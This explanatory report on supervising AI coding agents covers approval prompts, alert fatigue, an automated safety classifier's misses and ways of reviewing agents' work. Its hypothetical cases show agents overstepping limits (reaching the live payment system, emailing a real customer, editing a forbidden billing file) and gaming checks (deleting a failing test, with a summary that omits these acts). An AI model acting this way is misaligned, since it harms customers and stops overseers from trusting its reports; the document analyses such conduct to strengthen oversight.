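Suppose Ruth starts the three agents at 9:00 with the plans she wrote for them, then begins her document. She will check agent A every 20 minutes and the other two once an hour, as worked out earlier. She has set a sound to play if any agent tries to touch live customer data or the payment system. Questions and errors turn a card at the edge of her screen yellow. Completed tasks and weak warnings change the card without blinking.

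| Time | Event | What Ruth does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9:08 | Agent C finishes its first test file and starts another | Nothing. This is routine progress, and the card updates silently |
| 9:14 | Agent B asks whether it may add outside software to generate card codes | Finishes her paragraph and answers at 9:19 |
| 9:20 | **Planned check of agent A** | Sees that its next step is to rename a field in the order records, and tells it to keep the name |
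| 9:31 | The monitoring program notes that agent B has run the same failing test four times | Keeps writing. The warning waits on B's card |
| 9:40 | **Planned check of agent A** | Finds A on track, then opens B because of the warning and explains the rule for expired cards |
| 9:47 | **Interruption:** agent A tries to test its fix on the live payment system, and the tool blocks it | Types a few words of her next sentence, pauses A and gives it a test account |
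| 9:55 | Agent C reports that it has finished | Keeps writing. The card shows "finished, not checked" |
| 10:00 | **Planned check of all three agents** | Reads the changes and tests the results |

Ruth spends 13 minutes on the agents before 10:00 if answering B takes one minute, each check of A takes three, looking at B takes two and the interruption takes four. That leaves 47 minutes for her document, including stretches of 19 and 17 minutes. She has to stop mid-sentence once. If every event interrupted her immediately, she would have to stop five times in addition to her planned checks.

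Agent B waited five minutes for its answer, which did the shop no harm. Because Ruth answered just before a planned check, she had to find her way back into the document only once. The 9:20 check was useful because the display showed A's next step. If she had checked five minutes later, A might already have renamed the field, and C's tests would have been wrong.

The event at 9:47 justified an interruption even though the tool had blocked the command. An agent that tries to reach the live system has misunderstood its limits and may look for another way to do the same thing. A permission request for a routine command would not have justified an interruption.

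The hour would have looked just as calm to Ruth if agent C had written tests that pass no matter what the code does. C would have asked no questions, hit no errors and stayed within its files, and its card would have gone from running to finished as usual. Ruth would find out only after 10:00, when she broke the order history on purpose and the tests still passed.

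## Answering an agent's requests for approval

When agent B asked at 9:14 whether it could add outside software, Ruth was in the middle of a paragraph about something else. To answer properly, she had to recall what B was working on and what its plan allowed, understand exactly what it wanted to install, and work out the effects, such as whether the software would also run on the live shop after the release. She could have pressed Enter in a second without doing any of this, and B would have continued in the same way.

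Most requests give the supervisor little help in deciding whether to approve them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that the typical prompt is a raw command on a single line. A command to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the file contains. That example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what would happen to the files.

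Even a clearly worded request can leave out the decisive fact. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient and the file name look fine, but the user can't see from the request that the agent has copied the raw invoices into the file.

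Hossain and colleagues tested how much a better request helps. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four displays.

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
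| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same information, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The further gain from arranging it could be chance, since only 20 people used each display. Careful decisions took twice as long as quick ones, and people rated the work as considerably more demanding. At 33 seconds each, the thirty requests from the developer's morning would take 16 or 17 minutes, not counting the time to get back into her document. Half the requests these volunteers saw were harmful, so they had far more reason to read them than Ruth has.

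### How harmless requests train people to say yes

Hospitals have dealt with this problem for longer. When a doctor prescribes a drug or opens a patient's record, the software may show a warning or reminder, which the doctor can override to carry on. Overriding an alert corresponds to approving an agent's request, because both end the interruption.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They were 10% less likely to accept reminders for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. After overriding a reminder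 for a patient, clinicians overrode 87.9% of the repeats for that patient in the same year. For drug alerts, the figure was 99.9%.

Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians were less likely to accept alerts when each visit brought more of them and when more were repeats, which probably told the clinician nothing new. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept alerts. Acceptance of six new reminders showed no general decline over the following months, so the records don't support the idea that people stop noticing an alert they have seen too often. Timing may also matter. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they had opened a record for another purpose.

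These were observations of clinicians at work, so the repeated warnings may not have caused the overrides. Many overrides were probably correct, since a doctor with good reason to ignore a warning in March may have the same reason in June. But correct overrides can also create a habit. If Ruth has rightly approved the same test command twenty times, she may see no point in reading the next request, which could look the same but name a different database.

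Some developers say they don't read approval requests carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent. These answers are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more people have become careless than admit it.

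### What Anthropic's usage data show

Users of Claude Code accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Neither post explains the difference. Users may have become less careful, but better agents or a different mix of commands could also have raised the rate.

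According to the later post, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users often reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the gap does not show that they are 13 times as good at spotting danger in plans as in individual requests.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting Claude in 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work Claude does between the user's instruction and the moment it stops.

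Anthropic reads this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That fits the data, since someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt. But people who reach 750 sessions may also take on harder work that needs more correction. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). So experienced users stay involved, but the figures don't show that they stop more harmful actions.

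According to the report, a rule requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic benefits commercially when its agents run for longer, but the clinical evidence also supports this view.

### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

An excellent supervisor could approve 97% of an agent's requests, though that rate sounds careless. Suppose two people each review the same 1,000 requests, 10 of which are harmful, and each approves 970.

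| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests approved | 970 | 970 |
| Harmful requests refused | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Harmless requests refused | 20 of 990 | 29 of 990 |
| Correct decisions | 980 | 962 |

Reviewer 1 prevents all the harm, while Reviewer 2 lets nine harmful actions through and holds up the agent more often. Their approval rates are identical because nearly all the requests are harmless.

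The useful figures are the share of harmful requests a reviewer refuses and the share of harmless requests they approve, which is why Hossain and colleagues report both. Counting correct decisions is misleading, because someone who approves all 1,000 requests without reading them gets 990 right, more than even Reviewer 1. To calculate the two shares, someone has to know which requests were harmful, for instance by planting some on purpose.

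### Does automated checking beat human approval?

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with an automated check, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. By November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, except for a configuration that handles health data, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

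In auto mode, Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. A second AI model, the classifier, checks most other actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and Claude's commands but not Claude's explanations, so that those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way or asks the user.

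Anthropic claimed in August that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. For the most direct comparison, it hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran in either case.

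The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence so far of approval fatigue with an AI agent. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode let through, so adding one of them as a second check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

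The testers were not working on their own projects, though, and a mistake would not have harmed them, so they may have read less carefully than someone whose customers' orders were at risk. The comparison is also incomplete because the post does not report how often either the testers or auto mode rejected harmless commands in this study.

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode and tasks, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work. The flagged sessions may also not be representative of the rest.

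Anthropic also worked with two outside organisations, Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs, which tested how auto mode handled deliberate attacks. The post gives no results for human reviewers in those tests, so the tests do not show whether auto mode performs better than a person.

Anthropic was more cautious in its earlier engineering post. The classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Some of the 52 cases were collected because an employee had caught and refused the action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic calls auto mode an improvement on having no checks, but not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

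Independent evidence is thin and less favourable to automation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise 18 simulated everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some people decided on each action themselves, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote standing rules in advance. Compared with the rule-writers, those who decided on each action blocked 20 percentage points more of the unwanted actions, and the automated reviewer blocked 14.5 points more. The small difference between these two results could be due to chance.

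The two studies seem to differ because people check requests well when bad ones are common and the session is short, and badly when bad ones are rare and the session is long. In Yan's experiment, more than a third of the 18 requests were bad. In Anthropic's, one dangerous command appeared among what could be dozens of routine ones. Ruth's mornings are much more like Anthropic's experiment, so she should probably let software screen the routine requests. Neither study shows that software would do better than her on a few serious decisions she had time to consider.

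### Remedies and what they cost

Fixed limits save the most attention because they leave the supervisor with fewer decisions. If agent A has no access to the live payment system, Ruth never has to decide whether the agent may use it. But somebody has to set the limits and change them when a task needs something they don't allow.

Limits help less when they only postpone the decision. Participants who wrote rules in Yan's study could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but writing the rules took time, so they did not reliably save time overall. They had themselves approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

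An "always allow" button can also grant permissions that nobody intended. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they used it just to get rid of prompts. The tool tested in that study restricted each such permission to something specific, such as one folder, so a hasty click gave the agent less access. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

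With automated screening, the supervisor sees fewer requests, but she depends on a system that will sometimes miss a harmful one. She also gets less practice at judging requests, which is the problem Bainbridge described. The requests that still reach her deserve more attention than before. Claude Code, for example, goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A prompt at that point may mean the agent has misunderstood its limits.

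If the agent groups ten related actions for review, Ruth has to catch up on its work once instead of ten times. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes together. This suits only actions she can undo, because she reviews them afterwards. She is also more likely to overlook one bad change among nine good ones. Approving a plan beforehand avoids the late review but commits her before she knows the details.

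For serious actions, a tool can slow the supervisor down by imposing a delay or asking for a written reason. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Some hospitals have made clinicians justify overriding severe alerts, but *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* finds only that this is feasible at single sites. If writing a reason takes 30 seconds, Ruth would spend a minute on two requests but 15 minutes on thirty, and by the thirtieth she would probably be typing "fine" without thinking.

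People also dislike this kind of friction even when it helps them. The same position paper cites initial evidence that users may prefer systems that do less to curb their overreliance. The most careful group in the convoy experiment gave the lowest usability ratings. According to Anthropic's August post, users started a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks bypassed altogether. A company that judges its approval prompts by customer satisfaction is therefore likely to remove useful friction along with useless friction.

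That leaves a short list of actions that always need a person's approval. In a simulation, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter, though the simulation relied on an assumption about how quickly people tire. Anthropic's February report estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface were irreversible. If only those actions needed approval, there would be eight requests for every 1,000 actions. The estimate came from Anthropic's own model, which could not always distinguish real actions from tests, and some reversible actions belong on the list too.

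### Sorting ten actions

Ruth can draw up her list by asking whether she could undo each action and how many people or systems it would affect before she undid it.

| Action | Can she undo it? | What does it reach? | What she decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the billing code | Nothing to undo | Nothing | Allow |
| Edit a checkout file in the agent's own copy | Yes, from the saved version | That copy | Allow, and review when the task is finished |
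| Delete and rebuild the agent's test database | Yes, in minutes | That agent | Allow |
| Add outside software to the agent's copy | Usually | That copy, and the shop after release | Screen automatically, then ask at the next planned check |
| Rename a field in the order records | Yes, with some rework | Other agents | Ask at the next planned check |
| Merge a finished change into the shared code | Yes, until others build on it | Colleagues | Ask once for the whole change |
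| Release the new checkout page | The page, but not wrong charges | Every customer | Always ask, with a written reason |
| Refund a customer | Rarely | One customer and the shop's accounts | Always ask |
| Send an error log with customer names to an outside service | No | Everyone named in it | Always ask, with a written reason |
| Delete the table of live orders | Only from a backup | The whole shop | Block, and do it herself if it is ever necessary |

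The command that deletes the test database may differ by only one word from the one that deletes the live orders, so Ruth has to sort actions by their effect. Even read-only access isn't always safe, because she can't get a customer's details back once they have reached an outside service. Nearly all practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, but 62% would never let an agent see sensitive data.

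Some actions don't fit the two questions well. Turning off a log is easy to undo and affects nobody directly, but it makes everything the agent does afterwards harder to check, so it should need a person's approval. A series of permitted steps can also add up to a forbidden action, as with the auditor's file. Checking each step against the table would not have revealed this, and Ruth could have noticed it only if the request showed where the file's contents came from.

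Suppose 24 of the morning's thirty requests belong in the first three rows, four can wait for a planned check, and two concern the live shop. Ruth now has two decisions that need her full attention straight away, so she can afford a minute or two for each. For the release of agent A's fix, the request might read:

> Your plan reads, "Stop the double charges. Leave past orders alone." Agent A wants to release its fix to the live shop. The fix changes how the shop charges every card. You can restore the old version in two minutes, but you can't undo charges made in the meantime. All 41 tests passed at 11:20. You have not opened two of the five changed files.

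The request repeats the supervisor's instructions, so she doesn't have to remember them, and lists the files she still has to read. As in Hossain and colleagues' design, the facts about the action should come from a separate record of what the agent did, not from the agent's account.

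## Catching up and reviewing after time away

An approval request gives Ruth one action to decide on, but after a two-hour meeting she has to work out for herself what needs her attention. The agent may have finished, stopped, or spent an hour and a half building the wrong thing. She also remembers less about the task than she did when she left.

### What an absence costs

Psychologists usually measure the disruption from an interruption by the resumption lag, the time a person needs to take the first step on the old task again. In simple laboratory tasks, this lag is short. People in *Opportune moments for task interruptions* lost about half a second, regardless of the interruption's length. In *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning*, people following a memorised procedure took 4.2 seconds to resume after long interruptions and 2.1 seconds after short ones. People can also fail to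 resume at all because they often forget the suspended task, according to *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts*.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2018) cites research in which programmers resumed only a small percentage of interrupted tasks within a minute. They have to rebuild the information needed to carry on, which *Task Interruptions in Requirements Engineering* (2017) calls the problem state, and this takes longer after a longer absence.

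An agent keeps working while its supervisor is away, unlike a half-written paragraph, which stays as it was left. Labonté and Vachon (2021), in *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions*, studied a task that also changed while people were away. They analysed results from 110 people who followed five red dots among seven black ones as all the dots drifted across a screen. On some trials, arithmetic problems replaced the dots for 5, 15 or 30 seconds while the dots kept moving out of sight. The dots then reappeared, all black, and people had to pick out the five that had been red.

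After longer interruptions, people responded more slowly and found fewer dots. After 30 seconds, they found an average of 2.53 of the five dots, compared with the 2.08 expected from guessing. People with better working memory were more accurate after every length of interruption, and people who were good at visual search resumed faster after the two longer ones. Labonté and Vachon conclude that people both remember the old scene and rebuild it by looking at the new one. However, neither ability explained much of the difference in performance between people, and the dots moved so slowly that their old positions were still useful clues.

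After Ruth has been away for two hours, her memory of an agent's files will be a less reliable guide to their current state. Her goal has probably not changed, but she may have forgotten parts of it. It makes sense for her to reread the written plan to remind herself of the goal, and to look at the work itself to see its current state.

### Taking the wheel and regaining control

Driving researchers have studied a faster version of the same problem. In a conditionally automated car, the driver can do something else until the car issues a takeover request. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, define takeover time as the time from that request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. They cite an analysis of 520 cases in which average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.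 A warning timed for the average driver comes too late for drivers who take far longer.

Drivers who have just taken over from an automated car may still drive badly. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) combined data from two simulator experiments in which people played a puzzle game on a phone until they had to take over. Their eyes settled on the road about two seconds after the takeover, their steering became steady after about eight seconds, and their speed became steady after eight to ten. Their skin conductance, a sign of stress, had still not settled when the measurements ended.

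Those measurements covered only about the first 17 seconds, so they could not show recovery that took longer. Gruden and colleagues cite other experiments in which drivers took between 11.5 and 28.7 seconds on average to report being stable. In another, about a quarter of drivers spent more than ten seconds of every minute outside their lane for over five minutes.

These times don't apply to coding agents, but the distinction probably does. Ruth can type "continue" three seconds after sitting down, which would look like a quick recovery in a log of response times. Unlike the driver, she can usually pause first.

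### A procedure for catching up

Programmers returning to their own work commonly go back to where they stopped, reread the assignment, run the program or look through the change history, according to research summarised in *A Visual Narrative Path from Switching to Resuming a Requirements Engineering Task* (2017). A supervisor can use the same methods, but she also has to find out what the agent did in her absence. After pausing it, she can take five steps:

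1. **Reread the goal**, including the limits and any later changes. She does this before opening the agent's summary, so that she doesn't adopt its version of the task.
2. **Inspect the present state.** She runs the program or opens the finished document and tries it.
3. **List the irreversible actions**, such as payments, deletions and messages to other people. If one has done harm, she deals with it before going on.
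4. **Compare the agent's summary with the underlying record.** For each claim that matters, she finds the command, test result or file that supports it. Then she looks for important actions that the summary leaves out.
5. **Decide whether to continue, redirect or stop.** She lets the agent continue if the work fits the goal, and redirects it if she can isolate the mistake. If she can't tell what happened, or much of the work rests on a wrong assumption, she stops it.

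The fourth step is needed because a short summary of many actions can hide the decisive one, according to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026).

Ruth won't always have time for all of this. Most steps have a shorter version, at a price.

| Step | Shorter version | What she may miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reread the goal | Read only the limits and the test of success | Work on something the plan excluded |
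| Inspect the present state | Try only the main function | Faults in unusual cases, such as an expired gift card |
| List irreversible actions | Have software filter the record for them | Kinds of action the filter doesn't cover |
| Compare summary and record | Check only the claims her decision depends on | Actions the summary never mentions |
| Decide | Leave the agent paused until later | Nothing but time, if no harm is still spreading |

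She should not skip the third step, because a customer who got a wrong email or charge may need help right away. The studies above support some of the steps but did not test the sequence.

### Three ways of showing what an agent did

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better display of the agent's work could make much of this unnecessary. Its three studies at Microsoft Research each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

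In the first study, people ran three tasks at once with the existing display, a long list of steps with summaries in between. One of nine completed attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to collect recipes and ten of twelve attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which only three people noticed. One person who ordered a pizza with side dishes read in the log that the cart held three items and believed it, though the cart held only two. This is a good reason to check the current state as well as the log.

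The second study compared three new designs. People imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was correct.

| Design | What it showed | Right judgement when the answer was wrong | Right judgement overall | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps in order | 39% | 57% | 390 seconds |
| Citation | A written explanation linked to screenshots | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
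| Specification | Requirements the answer had to meet, and assumptions the agent had made | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

The comparison is rough because each design was used with different tasks. But people's explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. They often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable, but a process can look reasonable and still include an error, such as a misread price.

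For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full trace, so that clicking on a requirement led to the evidence for it. Twelve new people each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard one. Half the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

| | Standard interface | New interface |
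| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when rightly accepting an answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when wrongly accepting an answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People recognised errors about 40 seconds faster, though with so few participants even that could be chance. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. The two extra correct judgements were right answers that people no longer rejected, and they accepted just as many wrong answers as before.

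The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the standard interface, people felt less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than a right one, so their doubt was a useful warning. With the new interface, they felt about equally sure in both cases. A supervisor with little time rechecks the results she doubts, and with the new interface that would no longer have helped her find the errors.

Green ticks may have contributed. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. People in the study could also redo the task in a browser, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces, and many said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life. A larger study might find a gain in accuracy. Until one does, Ruth should use a ticked checklist to find the evidence, then read it herself.

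### Reviewing code that one did not write

Developers already rely heavily on checking agents' work afterwards. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. It describes four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time, and reviewing the result. The developers talked most about reviewing the result. They rarely monitored running agents, possibly because they assigned small tasks that finished quickly.

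Developers found it hard to understand the code because they had not written it. One wanted to make a very small change, such as adjusting a font size, and spent "quite a bit of time" understanding the code first. Another compared reading the code to reading somebody else's handwriting. Corrections add to the work because an agent asked to fix one thing may change others, and the developer then has to review everything again.

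The developers used four shortcuts to cope, each with a clear use and a clear weakness. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, so habits may differ at other workplaces.

Some developers judged the result by the plan. Reading a plan is a good way to catch a bad approach before the agent starts, but supervisors can learn little from it about what the agent then did, because agents depart from plans, as the developers on Reddit complained.

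Others trusted passing tests. This is sound if a person has reviewed the tests, the tests cover the requirements that matter, and the agent could not write, change or delete them. One developer was willing to ignore the code entirely if humans were "100% responsible for test cases". *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects that merge some changes without review skipped it for 69% of agents' changes to tests, compared with 25% of agents' bug fixes. The projects probably consider changes to tests low-risk, but anyone who then accepts code because it passes those tests is relying on tests that nobody checked.

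For some work, tests are the wrong evidence. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) suggests that an agent should produce whatever makes its work easiest to check. For a program that processes data, this might be a short note on how it handled missing values.

The third shortcut was skimming. A quick look can reveal an unnecessary function or a change to a file the agent should have left alone, but not a mistake in code that looks sensible.

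Developers deferred to agents on subjects they didn't know. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, and said he had "reviewed every line and they looked legit". Deference is acceptable for a prototype that can fail harmlessly, but not for payment code. Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when they agreed. Agreement is useful evidence if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but weak evidence if the prompt left out a fact they both needed.

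### When output grows faster than review

These shortcuts become more tempting as agents produce more work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it.

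The company reached the goal after ten months. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total had also tripled, roughly nine times as many pull requests went without human review as before.

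The remaining human review also became thinner, as the share of pull requests with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. This suggests that reviewers had little more attention to give, though it doesn't prove that they stopped looking, since a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without commenting.

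Even so, the merge rate stayed nearly flat, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature within two weeks of an AI-written change. If lighter review had let through many changes that immediately broke the product, these figures should have worsened. He and colleagues reasonably read them as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

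Merge and revert rates are poor evidence that the reviews were good enough. The merge rate stays high if reviewers approve everything. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo it. If agent B's gift cards fail when they expire a year from now, the fault won't appear in this year's figures. A revert rate can also hold steady while the number of reverts grows. Here, reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, more slowly than pull requests as a whole.

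This was one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds generally less human review where there are more signs of AI automation. But the gap between AI-assisted and other changes disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, the typical project merged almost nothing without review, and unreviewed merges of agents' changes were becoming less common.

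### A session left alone for two hours

Suppose Ruth asks agent B at 13:00 to let customers send gift cards by email, then goes to a workshop. Nobody stands in for her. When she returns at 15:00, the agent has written, "Customers can now email gift cards. All 46 tests pass. I also tidied up the checkout code."

If the agent worked the whole time at the average rate in the TraceLab logs, reading everything it wrote would take her about seven hours. She pauses the agent and reads the plan first. This takes two minutes and reminds her that billing files are off limits and that the shop must refuse expired cards, which she had forgotten.

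Next she spends four minutes checking the current state of the work. She sends a gift card to a test mailbox, and it arrives. She runs the tests herself, and all 46 pass with none skipped. She doesn't merge the change yet, because she doesn't trust passing tests alone.

Instead, Ruth filters the record for anything an agent did outside its own copy of the project. At 13:48, agent B used the shop's live mail service to send a trial gift card to an address from some sample orders. The address belongs to a real customer. Ruth had required the agent to ask before issuing refunds, but had not thought to do the same for emails. She removes its access to the mail service, cancels the card and asks customer support to write to the customer. Finding and handling the email takes her eight minutes.

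She then spends six minutes comparing the summary with the record.

| Agent B's summary | What Ruth finds |
| --- | --- |
| Customers can email gift cards | True, as her own trial showed |
| All 46 tests pass | True, but there were 47 at 13:00. The agent deleted the test for expired cards |
| It tidied up the checkout code | It also changed a billing file |
| Nothing about sending email | It sent a card to a real customer |

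The summary was accurate, and checking only what it said would not have led her to the email. The test run could not reveal the deleted test either, because a missing test can't fail. She found the deletion by comparing the list of tests with the one from 13:00.

Ruth restores the test and it fails, which means the shop now accepts expired cards. She considers stopping the session. One of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed always restarts with a better prompt, because an agent that he tries to redirect "doesn't get back on track". But Ruth continues the session because the email feature works and she can isolate both faults. She undoes the billing change and tells the agent to make the shop refuse expired cards without changing the tests. If the agent breaks another limit, she will start a new session.

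The decision takes two minutes, bringing the total to 22. She has opened only three of the nine changed files, so she adds a line to the plan listing the six she still has to read before anyone merges the work.

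## Protecting supervisors from fatigue and loss of skill

Ruth had to be alert enough to compare two lists of tests and find the one that agent B had deleted. She also had to know the shop's code well enough to see why that test mattered. A long day of supervising can make her less alert, but a night's sleep usually fixes that. Rest won't restore her knowledge of the code, which may fade over months in which agents do all the coding.

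### Fatigue within a day

*When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) draws on a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. The survey asked whether they had ever experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity". Of those who used AI, 14% said yes, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). ITPro reports 18% for software engineers.

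Rogelberg (2026) writes in *'AI brain fry' is real* that people whose work with AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. She gives reading and interpreting a language model's text as an example of high oversight, and an AI agent completing administrative tasks as an example of low oversight. Reading and judging therefore seem to be the tiring part, and a careful supervisor of coding agents does both all day.

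People who used up to three AI tools reported higher productivity, while those who used four or more reported much lower productivity. A developer can run six sessions in one tool, so this result doesn't establish a limit of three agents, even though the queueing model gave the same number.

Workers with this kind of fatigue also reported 11% more minor errors, 39% more major errors and 33% more decision fatigue, according to UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it's affecting your business*. Of these workers, 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of the others.

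The survey can't show how tired supervisors are on an ordinary day, because someone who had one bad afternoon last year gave the same answer as someone who is exhausted every evening. People were asked about fatigue caused by AI, so they had to judge for themselves whether AI or a deadline had tired them. Overworked people may also take up more tools to cope, in which case tool use would correlate with fatigue even if the tools did no harm. BCG sells advice on introducing AI, but it writes in its summary only that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion.

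One worker's description suggests why supervising several agents could be tiring even when each runs well. He told CBS News, for *Is AI productivity prompting burnout?*, that one task might take five seconds, another 50 seconds and another five minutes, so he was constantly waiting and "changing gears". Task times in the TraceLab logs vary similarly.

Measurements of behaviour would be better evidence than any of these reports. The closest to this is Anthropic's test of approval prompts, in which people refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, but habit could explain the decline just as well as tiredness could.

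### Do experts lose skill when AI helps them?

Some of the best evidence on experts comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel with a camera. A common measure of their work is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that detects possible growths during the examination, and doctors then used it or worked without it depending on the appointment date.

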